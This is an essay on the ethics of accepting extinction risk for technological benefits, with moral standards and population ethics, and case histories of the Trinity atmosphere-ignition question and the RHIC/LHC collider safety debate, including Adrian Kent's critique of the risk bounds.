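# Whether a technology's benefits can justify a risk of human extinction

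## The question and the moral standards used to answer it

Some technologies could bring large benefits but also carry some chance of killing everyone. The scientists who tested the first atomic bomb in 1945 had to consider whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and later writers have raised similar worries about physics experiments, engineered organisms and artificial intelligence. In each case, someone has to decide whether the benefits justify the risk, and there is no agreed moral standard for doing so.

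Extinction risk is the probability that an action or technology leads to the death of all humans. Existential risk is a broader term, which Nick Bostrom uses in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) to cover both premature extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

Most of what follows uses one hypothetical example. A laboratory has developed a technology that would cure most disease. Using it has a 1 in 100 chance of killing everyone, and otherwise it works as promised. Should anyone use it?

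Seth Baum's *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (2014) is an early general statement of the problem. It defines a great downside dilemma as any situation where civilisation must choose whether to take a risk that would greatly improve the human condition if it worked out but could end civilisation if it did not. Baum's examples include the first nuclear test, radio messages to extraterrestrials, schemes to cool the planet and artificial general intelligence (AI able to reason across many domains, as people do).

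### Three questions

People who argue about the disease cure are often answering different questions. One is whether the gamble is good on balance, meaning that the world's prospects are better with it than without it. Another is whether anyone has the right to take it on behalf of 8 billion people. A third is what rule a government should adopt for technologies of this kind.

Whether a gamble has good odds and whether someone may take it are separate questions, and their answers can differ. A trustee who bets a family's savings without asking may wrong the family even if the odds are excellent. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, separates the theory of which outcomes are better from the theory of what people ought to do, and assumes only that the first has some bearing on the second. What rule governments should follow is a third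 question, because the rule has to work even when officials are wrong about the odds or the people supplying the estimates have a financial stake in the result.

### Five standards

Most formal treatments begin with expected value, the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Risk analysts commonly build this into the word "risk" itself, which in their usage, according to *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, often means the probability of an unwanted event times a measure of how bad it would be. Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, works the sum for a technology with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive:

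$$8{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 8{,}000 \text{ expected deaths}$$

If a cure for a disease carries a 1 in 100 risk of human extinction, the expected number of deaths is 80 million. That number is an average, since either nobody dies or everybody does, and the first is far more likely. A defender of expected value would weigh the lives the cure saves against the 80 million expected deaths.

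Comparing risks by expected deaths has awkward results even when the risks are small. The entry on risk in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies with a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. If all deaths count equally, the expected tolls are 0.001 and 0.0005, so one must prefer the gamble with fifty lives. This method leaves out risk aversion, which means giving worse outcomes more weight than their probability warrants or valuing each further gain less than the last. It also ignores fairness. Exposing one person to a 90% chance of death (0.9 expected deaths) comes out better than exposing a hundred people to a 1% chance each (1.0), although the person facing the 90% risk has an obvious complaint.

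An acceptable-risk limit is a stated probability of disaster above which an activity may not go ahead. Its appeal is mostly practical, since an official can check an estimate against a number and a developer knows in advance what to prove. Some such limit also seems hard to avoid. Häggström would not object to a traffic manoeuvre with a 10<sup>-30</sup> chance of killing him, and he thinks the same chance of an AI model ending civilisation is hardly cause for concern. It is harder to say where above 10<sup>-30</sup> the limit should be. The philosopher Robert Nozick, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, noticed that a moral tradition in which stealing a pin violates someone's rights sets no minimum size for harms that are certain. It is then difficult to see why it should set a minimum probability for harms that are uncertain. A fixed limit also applies the same test to a cure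 for most disease as to a new brand of toothpaste, and the article *Risk Ethics* says that a limit set without regard to benefits is implausible in itself.

A stricter standard absolutely prohibits any act that raises the probability of human extinction, but nobody could fully obey it. *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) discusses the general form of this objection, that a right against every imposed risk would rule out all ordinary activities. Driving through a town, for example, slightly raises the chance that a resident dies. Häggström extends the objection to global catastrophe, arguing that even crossing a street has some minute chance of starting a disaster, since wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 led to a world war. Bostrom makes a related objection to maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst case is best. Every option's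 worst case includes extinction, if only because some physical upheaval in a remote galaxy might already be on its way here. A consistent follower of maximin would therefore choose whatever is most enjoyable on the assumption that the end is near. Defenders of a prohibition must explain which risks are serious enough to count, and doing so tends to reintroduce a limit on acceptable risk.

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that call for restraint when serious harm is possible, even without proof that it will occur. Hans Jonas defended a severe version that forbids risking humanity as a whole. A more modest legal version entered the Rio Declaration and European treaty law in 1992. It means roughly that authorities may, and often should, act before the evidence is conclusive if scientists have reasonable grounds to suspect a danger to health or the environment. The legal version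 helps more when people dispute whether a danger exists than in the case of the disease cure, where everyone accepts the 1 in 100 risk but disagrees on how to respond.

Consent standards focus on whether the people who bear a risk agree to it, rather than on the size of the risk. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, contrasts individual risks that people more often choose, such as a diet of saturated fats, with societal risks that people tend to bear involuntarily, such as those from liquefied natural gas facilities. Extinction risk is the extreme case, because it falls on infants and on people who have never heard of the technology. Yet if every refusal counts as a veto, one objector can stop any large project, and the result, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, would be a society of stalemates. Häggström accepts that objection and asks for democratic rather than individual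 consent.

### Whose lives count

The total of 8,000 expected deaths leaves out everyone not yet born. Whether that is a mistake depends on which of two moral views one accepts. On the person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only because of how it affects particular people, in this case those alive now. On the impersonal view, lives that may or may not come to exist also count.

The choice matters a great deal for the disease cure. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 8 billion people has 40 years left and that the cure would add ten. Using it carries a 1% risk of losing all 320 billion remaining years of life, an expected loss of 3.2 billion years. It also has a 99% chance of adding 80 billion years, an expected gain of about 79 billion. If only present people count, the expected gain is roughly 25 times the expected loss, which favors using the cure.

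The best-known illustration of what the impersonal view adds comes from Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*. Derek Parfit compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. He supposes that most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war. With 8 billion people alive that step costs 7.92 billion lives, and the step from 99% to 100% costs another 80 million. Parfit thought the last step very much the worse of the two. Civilisation began only a few thousand years ago and the Earth will remain habitable for at least a billion more, so the last step may destroy nearly all of civilised history. (The comparison does depend on the survivors recovering. If the remaining 1% died out within a generation, little would separate the two wars.)

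This conclusion does not depend on counting lives. Parfit expected classical utilitarians to agree with it because they would regret the lost happiness. He also expected agreement from people who see little value in a mere sum of happiness but care about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world, because the highest achievements in these areas probably lie ahead. Mogensen gives another reason why deaths alone cannot explain why extinction is bad. Even if humanity survives, billions of people will die, many of them horribly and early, but others will outlive them.

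Bostrom puts a number on the future. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time, it has room for 10<sup>18</sup> years of human life, or 10<sup>16</sup> lives of about a century each. Häggström puts that figure in place of the present population:

$$10^{16} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{10} = 10 \text{ billion expected deaths}$$

Nearly all of the lives counted here are future lives that would never begin. When they are included, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction carries a greater expected loss than the certain death of everyone alive today.

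The impersonal view does not always count against the gamble, because much depends on whether refusing means losing the cure forever or only delaying it. At a 1 in 100 risk of extinction, the disease cure carries an expected loss of 10<sup>14</sup> future lives, which far outweighs anything it could do for the present generation. If people could find the same cure later by a safe route, waiting would clearly be better. But if this is humanity's only chance, future people share the benefit, and ten extra years for each of 10<sup>16</sup> lives are worth about ten times the expected loss.

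The person-affecting view also has difficulties. Large policies change who meets whom, and so which people are born. Parfit argued that a policy causing catastrophe in the distant future may therefore be worse for no one, since its victims would not otherwise have existed. In a later lecture he said that such a policy could clearly be wrong, and he held that killing these people would be just as bad as killing people who would have existed anyway. He admitted that not everyone agreed. His argument also does not extend to the future people whom extinction would prevent from existing, since they would never exist to be victims.

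Many who resist the impersonal view hold that adding a happy person to the world makes it neither better nor worse. Mogensen, drawing on John Broome, shows how hard this is to state. Suppose Afryea has welfare level 5 in three worlds, living alone in the first and alongside Beom-seok in the other two. Beom-seok has level 5 in one of these and level 6 in the other. If adding him leaves the world exactly as good in both cases, the two larger worlds are equally good, even though one is better for him and worse for nobody. Defenders can reply that the larger and smaller worlds are not comparable in value. But the same incomparability can cancel real gains and losses elsewhere, and someone who accepts it may have trouble saying that human survival is better than extinction, even if all future lives go well.

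Other writers count future people but refuse to let a tiny probability multiplied by a vast stake settle the matter. Häggström describes such calculations as close to Pascal's Wager, the argument that a possible infinite reward makes belief in God worthwhile however small the chance that God exists. Bostrom, for example, also estimates that 10<sup>52</sup> lives are possible if future minds run on computers across the accessible universe. On that estimate, if crossing a street carried a 10<sup>-30</sup> risk of extinction, the expected loss would be 10<sup>22</sup> lives, and nobody could justify crossing. Mogensen notes that once a gamble can have infinitely many possible outcomes, natural extensions of the standard axioms of rational choice require an upper bound on how much any outcome can count. Without one, a person may prefer a gamble to every result it could produce. Under these axioms,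 a rational agent cannot value each additional life equally no matter how many lives there already are. David Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, criticizes the inputs instead, arguing that Bostrom's and similar estimates of the value of reducing existential risk are too high.

Häggström holds that 8,000 expected deaths deserve very serious weight but do not by themselves prove the act forbidden. That position seems reasonable for risks of one in a million. The Pascalian worry is much weaker for the disease cure, since 1 in 100 is not a tiny probability.

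### Gamble tests

Much of the argument about risky technologies appeals to intuition rather than to these sums. A gamble test is a thought experiment in which you decide whether you would accept a stated bet, and your answer is treated as a verdict on a real technology. Baum begins by asking whether you would play Russian roulette for a million dollars, with one bullet in a six-chamber revolver. He guesses that most of his readers would refuse, as he would. He then supposes that the player is broke and chronically ill, cannot afford treatment and may not have many years left. Playing might now make sense, even though the odds and the prize are the same.

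A test of this kind assumes that the odds are known, the benefit is specified, a safe alternative exists, and a single decision-maker takes the gamble only once. Real technologies tend to violate several of these assumptions.

The revolver has a known one in six chance of killing. In *From the casino to the jungle*, Sven Ove Hansson (2009) thinks most real decisions are more like entering a jungle that may contain unknown dangers, and he calls treating them as if they took place at a roulette table the "tuxedo fallacy". The disease cure's 1 in 100 risk is stipulated, but in a real decision someone would have to estimate it, and the estimate might be badly wrong.

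The benefit is also rarely as definite as a million dollars. Baum imagines an artificial general intelligence that is as likely to kill everyone as to double the number of people alive, with their lives going as well as before. The expected population is the same whether or not it is launched. If the chance of doubling rises to 51% and the chance of extinction falls to 49%, launching makes the expected population 2% larger. Baum asks whether humanity would then want to launch it, and leaves the question open. Anyone who would still refuse has rejected expected population as the measure of the benefit, and would have to say what should replace it.

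A healthy person who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe, but people who refuse a technology still face the baseline risk, the danger they face if no one uses it, including ordinary death from age and disease. Baum supposes that the artificial intelligence has a 50% chance of killing everyone, but that without it humanity has a 60% chance of dying out from other causes. If success would remove those other threats, launching raises the chance of survival from 40% to 50%. If people could reduce the 60% risk to below 50% by other means, however, declining to launch would be safer. Baum suggests that improving the general human condition would make such gambles less tempting.

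Baum's discussion of stratospheric geoengineering shows that the comparison is harder to make outside a stipulated case. The technique would cool the planet by injecting particles that block some sunlight. If a war or pandemic stopped the injections, temperatures would rise rapidly while the population was already in crisis, and Baum thought the combination could conceivably cause extinction. Forgoing the technique is also dangerous, because under some warming scenarios heat and humidity would at times exceed what mammals can survive across much of the land surface. Baum thought it quite plausible that civilisation could survive the worst of ordinary warming but not the sudden warming after injections stopped. In that case, he thought it should forgo geoengineering and accept the harm from ordinary warming. In 2014 he did not believe there was a good answer.

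Accepting a single gamble also differs from adopting a policy of accepting such gambles. If using a technology once carries a 1 in 100 chance of killing everyone, humanity has a 99% chance of surviving that use, but its chance of surviving 69 independent gambles at those odds is slightly below half.

Finally, Baum's Russian roulette player risks only his own life, while whoever uses the disease cure decides for 8 billion people. Some of them are healthy and cautious, and others are dying of the conditions it would treat. A person may accept the bet for herself and still have no authority to make it for them. If she refuses, she also decides for them, including those who had more to gain from the cure than she did.

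## The first atomic test and Arthur Compton's limit

In July 1945 the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build an atomic bomb, exploded its first bomb in the New Mexico desert in a test called Trinity. Three years earlier, some of the project's physicists had asked whether such an explosion could ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. Baum treats Trinity as the earliest case of his "great downside dilemma".

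### How the question arose

The worry came out of plans for a second, larger weapon. An atomic bomb releases energy by fission, which splits heavy nuclei such as uranium. Fusion releases energy by joining light nuclei, as happens in the Sun, but only at very high temperatures. According to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), Enrico Fermi suggested in 1941 that a fission explosion might be hot enough to start fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Edward Teller took up the idea and presented it in 1942 at a meeting in Berkeley with J. Robert Oppenheimer, Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others. Teller asked what a bomb that could ignite deuterium would do to the air, which is mostly nitrogen. Two nitrogen nuclei also release energy when they fuse, and if that energy heated the surrounding air enough to make more nitrogen fuse, the reaction might keep spreading.

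Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to take a train to see the physicist Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory and was on holiday by a lake in Michigan. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, place the trip in the summer of 1942, while Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* gives July 1943. The earlier date fits better with Bethe's recollection that Oppenheimer left during the Berkeley discussions.

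Meanwhile Bethe, the leading authority on fusion in stars, checked the idea. He asked whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react, since both are positively charged and repel each other strongly. He found it "just incredibly unlikely", as he told the journalist John Horgan in a 1991 interview that Horgan published in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (2023). Bethe recalled that Teller was quickly convinced, and so was Oppenheimer once he got back. Konopinski then did more careful calculations, and *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) credits him with showing before the test that ignition could not happen.

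All of this was theory, and Wiescher and Langanke think the physicists could not yet rule out ignition because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Some people at Trinity still had ignition in mind, though mostly as a joke. Fermi offered bets on whether the bomb would destroy the world. James Conant, a senior administrator of the project, wrote that when the flash lasted longer than he expected, he first thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

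### The physics of report LA-602

The fullest account of the reasoning is a Los Alamos report, LA-602, which Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller completed in August 1946, thirteen months after the test. Häggström is therefore mistaken in telling the story as if the report came first and the project went ahead despite its cautious ending. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943, so the wartime argument was probably similar.

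The report starts from the condition that burning spreads through air only if each newly heated region gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller therefore estimated both rates, and where they were unsure they chose the assumption that made ignition look more likely.

To estimate the energy gained, they assumed that every fusion reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the highest plausible amount. They also had to guess how often colliding nuclei would fuse. In their most pessimistic version, they counted every collision between two nitrogen nuclei as a reaction, whatever the speed, even though electrical repulsion would keep most of the nuclei apart at lower speeds.

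The hot air loses energy mainly through its electrons. Fast nuclei pass some of their energy to the electrons, which emit X-rays as they swerve past nuclei. Ordinary air is transparent to those X-rays, so the energy escapes. The inside of a star is opaque, which helps it stay hot. Even a fireball wide enough to trap its own radiation could not sustain the fusion, because filling that space with radiation at the required temperature would take far more energy than the fusion could supply.

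The three physicists called the ratio of loss to gain the safety factor:

$$\text{safety factor} = \frac{\text{rate of energy loss}}{\text{rate of energy gain from fusion}}$$

A reaction can sustain itself only if this ratio is below 1. They found that it stays above 1 at every temperature but shrinks as the air gets hotter. The nuclear historian Alex Wellerstein, in a comment that Horgan published with the interview, puts its lowest value at about 1.6 and says the physicists found that a bit uncomfortable. The ratio reaches this value at around 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees, which is thousands of times hotter than the centre of the Sun.

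No bomb could have heated enough air to that temperature. In a small hot region, the fast particles from each fusion would escape before heating anything, so the report considers a sphere of air 57 metres in radius, containing about 4 × 10<sup>31</sup> nuclei. Heating the nuclei alone to 10 MeV takes about 6 × 10<sup>32</sup> MeV. Complete fission of a kilogram of bomb material yields about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> MeV, so heating the sphere would take about 1,500 tonnes of material, even if no energy were wasted. Trinity's yield of about 20 kilotons corresponds to the fission of little more than one kilogram, roughly a millionth of that amount.

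Much larger bombs would face a further obstacle. In a big enough fireball, X-rays collide with hot electrons on the way out and carry off still more of the electrons' energy. Physicists call this Compton scattering, after the same Arthur Compton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on it.

For Trinity to ignite the atmosphere, nitrogen would thus have had to fuse at least 1.6 times as readily as a deliberately exaggerated estimate allowed, and the bomb would have had to be about a million times more powerful. This is a strong argument, but Konopinski, Marvin and Teller ended their report by leaving open a "distant probability" that some more complicated kind of burning could sustain itself. They added that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might do worldwide damage through shock and radioactive contamination. Because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory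 experimental basis, they called further work highly desirable.

Gregory Breit's group redid the calculation in 1951, at Teller's request, and reached essentially the same conclusion. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the fusion of nitrogen and oxygen nuclei. Wiescher and Langanke report that the measured probability was smaller than Teller and his colleagues had assumed. Physicists at the Livermore laboratory returned to the problem in the 1970s. They found that even the oceans would burn only if they held about twenty times as much deuterium as they do and the bomb were far beyond anything anyone could build.

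### Three in a million

The atmosphere question is famous largely because of a figure that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Her article was based on what she described as a conversation with Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage, in which Buck wrote that Compton had decided not to continue if the chance of vaporising the Earth proved to be more than about three in a million. The calculated figure was slightly lower, and the project continued.

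If this is true, it is a very early example of an acceptable-risk limit for human extinction. Some writers on AI have named a proposed measure, the "Compton constant", after it, but the evidence that Compton set such a limit is thin. The sentence about three in a million is Buck's paraphrase, printed fourteen years after the test. Philip Ball, who wrote the Nautilus article, questions how much of the interview took place, because many of Buck's quotations repeat almost word for word what Compton had written in his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*. As Wiescher and Langanke summarise the memoir, Compton and Oppenheimer agreed at the lake that more experiments were needed to confirm that the air would not ignite, but they did not set a numerical limit.

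The physicist Adrian Kent, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, also finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced the figure. He points out that LA-602 includes no estimate of the probability of catastrophe and nothing from which a reader could derive one. A safety factor of 1.6 means that losses exceed gains by 60% if the assumptions hold. Turning that into a probability would require estimating how likely the assumptions were to be wrong, and by how much. No record of anyone doing this for Compton has come to light. Bethe told Horgan that Compton never saw Bethe's or Konopinski's calculations, and that this was why he kept worrying. If Bethe remembered correctly, Compton had no figure to compare with his limit.

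Later retellings changed Compton's limit. In 1975 the radiation physicist Horace Dudley warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a nuclear explosion might set off a global chain reaction, and he cited three in a million as though it were the physicists' estimate of the risk. Horgan gives the limit as one in three million, which is nine times stricter.

Bethe replied to Dudley in the same journal that there had never been a probability of slightly less than three in a million, because ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He was right about the physics, but he had been more guarded soon after the war, when Time reported that he told a Senate committee it seemed "extremely unlikely" that atomic bombs could ignite the air or the sea. Teller wrote to Fermi in October 1945 that the risks had been greater at the first test than they would be for a hydrogen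 bomb, since the earlier conclusions relied on longer extrapolations from known facts. Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to make it sound safe by comparison. Wellerstein suspects that by 1991 Bethe was tired of the subject and played down the earlier concern.

Bethe's reply also conflates a fact of nature with what physicists knew about it. Whether nitrogen can burn in this way is fixed, and in that sense no probability is involved. But before anyone had measured the reaction, a careful physicist could have been slightly unsure of the answer, and a decision made in 1945 has to be judged on what people then had reason to believe. It was therefore reasonable to ask for a small probability, but there is no good evidence that anyone calculated one. The story of Compton's limit is best treated as an anecdote.

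### What could have justified the risk

Even as an anecdote, the limit shows what a risk of that size would mean. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945:

$$2{,}300{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{3}{1{,}000{,}000} = 6{,}900 \text{ expected deaths}$$

On the person-affecting view, a risk just under the limit would therefore have been worth taking if the test could be expected to save more than about 7,000 lives overall. American leaders believed that the bomb could make Japan surrender without a long and bloody invasion, but the bombs killed at least 150,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Whether the bombings saved lives on balance is still disputed, but so many lives were at stake that 7,000 expected deaths would rarely change whether the test was worth the risk.

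On the impersonal view, with Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> future lives in place of the 1945 population, the same risk comes to 30 billion expected deaths, about thirteen times the number of people then alive. Saving lives in the war could not make up for that. It would take a benefit that also reached into the distant future, such as preventing a tyranny that would otherwise have lasted for centuries.

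Compton seems to have had tyranny in mind. In Buck's article he prefers "the slavery of the Nazis" to a gamble with the survival of mankind. Taken literally, this rules out any chance of extinction, so it fits poorly with a limit of three in a million. Compton also compares the certainty of Nazi rule with the possibility of extinction, although in 1942 both were only possibilities. Building the bomb might ignite the air, and not building it might let Germany get one first.

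To set one danger against the other, suppose for illustration that having the bomb lowered the chance of a German victory by one in ten, and that the risk of ignition was three in a million. Going ahead is then the better bet unless extinction is more than about 33,000 times as bad as a German victory:

$$\frac{1/10}{3/1{,}000{,}000} \approx 33{,}000$$

Someone could easily accept those terms if they considered only the people alive in 1942, but probably not if they counted 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, unless German rule would also have ruined the long-term future.

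By the time of the test this argument no longer applied, because Germany had surrendered in May 1945 and the bomb could not make a German victory any less likely. Baum calls the wartime circumstances desperate but also notes that Japan was close to defeat. Much of the remaining hurry was diplomatic. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, had ordered the test for 16 July. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* explains that a postponement would have sent President Truman into the Potsdam conference without knowing whether the United States had a working bomb. That is a weak reason for taking even a tiny risk with everyone's life. But measuring nitrogen fusion might have taken years, and people were still dying in the war with Japan.

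The better defence of the test is that the physicists had strong grounds for believing there was no danger. If the shortfall in energy was close to the factor of a million that follows from LA-602, the estimated risk of three in a million was probably far too high, and the main remaining doubt was whether the physicists had made a mistake. If so, we can learn little from Trinity about how much extinction risk a benefit can justify, because the people in charge did not think they were accepting such a risk in exchange for a benefit.

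They did decide the matter among themselves, however. A few physicists judged the danger in secret, and the 2.3 billion people who would have died if they were wrong had no say. Daniel Ellsberg, in *The Doomsday Machine*, found no evidence that the scientists ever took the question to civilian leaders. In Germany, oddly, it did reach the head of government. The armaments minister Albert Speer recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise him that a chain reaction would stop, and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought of turning the Earth into a star. (Germany gave up on the bomb for practical reasons, according to Inside Science.)

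Wartime secrecy ruled out a public debate, but a review by physicists outside the project's inner circle might have been possible. In March 1946 Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate who specialised in high pressures, wrote to Bethe to ask whether a planned underwater test could ignite the sea. His letter gives some idea of how such a review would have gone. Bridgman admitted that he knew little nuclear physics and did not really expect a disaster. He still thought that an outsider would see very little justification for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe. He also feared that the public would turn against science if it learned how weak the argument for safety had been.

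## Particle colliders and how small a risk must be

The next serious argument about whether a physics experiment could end the world took place in peacetime and largely in public. It concerned two machines that smash particles together at close to the speed of light. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, was about to start up in 1999. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the European laboratory CERN near Geneva, was nearly ready in 2008. Even the critics discussed here mostly accepted that a disaster was very unlikely. They asked how small the risk has to be to be acceptable, and whether any safety argument is reliable enough to show that it is that small.

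### The feared disasters

In July 1999 *Scientific American* printed a letter from Walter Wagner about black holes at Brookhaven's collider, RHIC. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that RHIC could not credibly make one. He raised another possibility, the strangelet, but called a disaster of that kind "not plausible". Eric Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that questions about safety then spread through the media, and that within the month Brookhaven's director asked Wilczek and three colleagues for a report.

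Ordinary nuclei are made of two kinds of quark, up and down. A strangelet would be a small lump of matter that also contains many strange quarks, and some theorists have speculated that such matter could be more stable than ordinary nuclei. A negatively charged strangelet would attract and absorb a positively charged nucleus. It could then capture electrons, become negative again and absorb another nucleus. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) describes how this might continue until the whole Earth had become a ball about 100 metres in radius.

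Wilczek's committee published a revised version of its findings as *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues). The four physicists listed what a strangelet disaster would require. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it (strangelets) would have to last long enough to matter, their stable form would have to be negatively charged, and the collisions would have to produce them. They thought each of these unlikely, especially the last, because strangelets are cold and the collisions are extremely hot. Under one standard model of how particles clump together, the chance of making a typical dangerous strangelet during RHIC's lifetime was about 2 × 10<sup>-35</sup>.

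Another fear was vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state, and a violent enough collision might tip a tiny region into a lower one. The change would then spread outward at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

Black holes seemed the least likely danger at RHIC. A black hole can form only if a certain measure of gravity's strength is close to 1, and even generous assumptions put it at about 10<sup>-22</sup>. But some later theories allowed space to have extra dimensions, in which gravity could become strong at very short distances. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that advances in string theory undermined the assumptions behind Wilczek's reply. By 2008 black holes were the main worry about the LHC.

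### The cosmic-ray argument and its gaps

Physicists answered all three fears by pointing out that similar collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, constantly strike the Earth, the Moon and the stars, some with far more energy than any collider can supply. If such collisions were dangerous, the damage should be visible.

The argument works best for vacuum decay. Piet Hut and Martin Rees estimated in 1983 that about 10<sup>47</sup> comparable collisions had occurred in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us. RHIC would add about 2 × 10<sup>11</sup>. Jaffe and colleagues used these numbers to derive an upper bound of 2 × 10<sup>-36</sup> on the chance that RHIC would trigger vacuum decay, or 2 × 10<sup>-26</sup> if they counted only collisions between nuclei as heavy as gold.

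Strangelets are harder to rule out. The Moon is the natural place to look for evidence, because it has no atmosphere and cosmic rays hit the iron in its soil directly. But a cosmic ray hits a target at rest, so any strangelet it created would fly off at nearly the speed of light and probably break up before it could do any harm. A collider's beams meet head-on, so a strangelet created there may be almost stationary. The Moon could therefore have survived billions of years of cosmic rays even if a slow strangelet would destroy it.

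Dar and colleagues tried to close this gap by considering cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. Any slow strangelets made there would drift until they became part of new stars, which they would eventually consume in something like a supernova. Astronomers see no more than about five supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, which limits how often this can happen. From this limit, Dar and colleagues calculated that the risk from RHIC was at most 2 × 10<sup>-9</sup> per year, or 2 × 10<sup>-8</sup> over its planned ten years. If strangelets consumed stars slowly instead, the bound was a hundred times weaker.

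This argument also has a gap. A strangelet might survive the roughly ten-millionth of a second it needs to start growing inside a laboratory wall, but decay during the millions of years before a star forms. Jaffe and colleagues thought that possibility contrived. They preferred to rely on the Moon, and calculated several bounds that depend on which natural collisions count as similar enough to RHIC's. The table lists each published bound and the expected number of deaths, in a population of 6 billion, if the risk were as high as the bound allows.

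| Basis of the bound | Highest risk over ten years | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Moon: iron on iron, lower energy | 2 × 10<sup>-11</sup> | 0.12 |
| Moon: gold on iron, lower energy | 2 × 10<sup>-6</sup> | 12,000 |
| Moon: iron on iron, RHIC energy | 10<sup>-5</sup> | 60,000 |
| Moon: gold on iron, RHIC energy | no useful bound | – |
| Stars: fast destruction | 2 × 10<sup>-8</sup> | 120 |
| Stars: slow destruction | 2 × 10<sup>-6</sup> | 12,000 |

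The lunar collisions most like RHIC's give no useful bound on the risk. Jaffe and colleagues conceded that under worst-case assumptions there is "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit", and said their confidence came from theory.

### Adrian Kent's critique

The two teams had at first presented their bounds as reassuring in themselves. Adrian Kent, the physicist who doubted that anyone could have calculated Compton's three in a million, replied in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that most of the bounds were not small at all for a disaster of this size. The main bound from the stars allows up to 120 expected deaths, and the weakest bound from the Moon allows 60,000. (The journal version of 2004 doubled the second figure through a copying error, which Kent corrected in 2015.)

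The bound is compatible with a true risk of zero, which current theory implies, so Kent did not claim that RHIC would kill 120 people on average. He argued that anyone who relies on the bound alone must be willing to go ahead even if the risk is that high. He also assumed, as risk analysts usually do, that a small chance of an enormous loss is at least as bad as a certain loss of the same expected size. On that assumption, a 2 × 10<sup>-8</sup> chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as certainly killing 120 people. Kent thought it clear that no government would have approved a collider that was certain to kill 120 people, whatever physicists might learn from it. Álvaro De Rújula, one of the three physicists behind the bound, reportedly called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population, but that multiplication gives the expected number of deaths.

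The early mistakes were basic. Dar and colleagues concluded that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, but at their upper bound of 2 × 10<sup>-9</sup> a year, one catastrophe would be expected over that period. In the first version of their report, Wilczek's committee said that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error".

Kent later guessed how this had happened. Suppose the Moon has had 10,000 times as many chances of disaster as RHIC would create. If a disaster at RHIC were almost certain, the Moon should have suffered about 10,000 disasters, and its chance of surviving would be e<sup>-10,000</sup>, which is effectively zero and makes its survival sound overwhelmingly reassuring. But if the chance of disaster at RHIC were 1 in 10,000, the Moon should have suffered only one on average, and its chance of surviving would be e<sup>-1</sup>, or about 37%. So the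 Moon's survival rules out a near-certain disaster but is only weak evidence against a risk of 1 in 10,000.

After Kent complained, the committee withdrew its reassuring remarks and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. Kent understood that the US government had based its authorisation of RHIC partly on the original version, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again.

He then asked what limit would be consistent with existing safety policy. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board told operators of nuclear waste sites to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it fell below one in a million per year. The people most exposed typically numbered between a few and a few hundred, and the accidents in question would typically kill fewer than ten. Kent took the policy to mean that a yearly risk above one in a million of killing about five people is unacceptable, which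 is 5 × 10<sup>-6</sup> expected deaths a year. Spread over 6 billion people, the same expected toll allows a yearly extinction risk of only

$$\frac{5 \times 10^{-6}}{6 \times 10^{9}} \approx 10^{-15}$$

The main bound from the stars is about two million times higher than this. Kent's calculation leaves out future people and risk aversion, and including either would make the limit stricter. He also estimated the number of future lives much as Bostrom did, but with ten times as many people alive at once. Including those 10<sup>17</sup> lives lowers his limit to 10<sup>-22</sup> a year.

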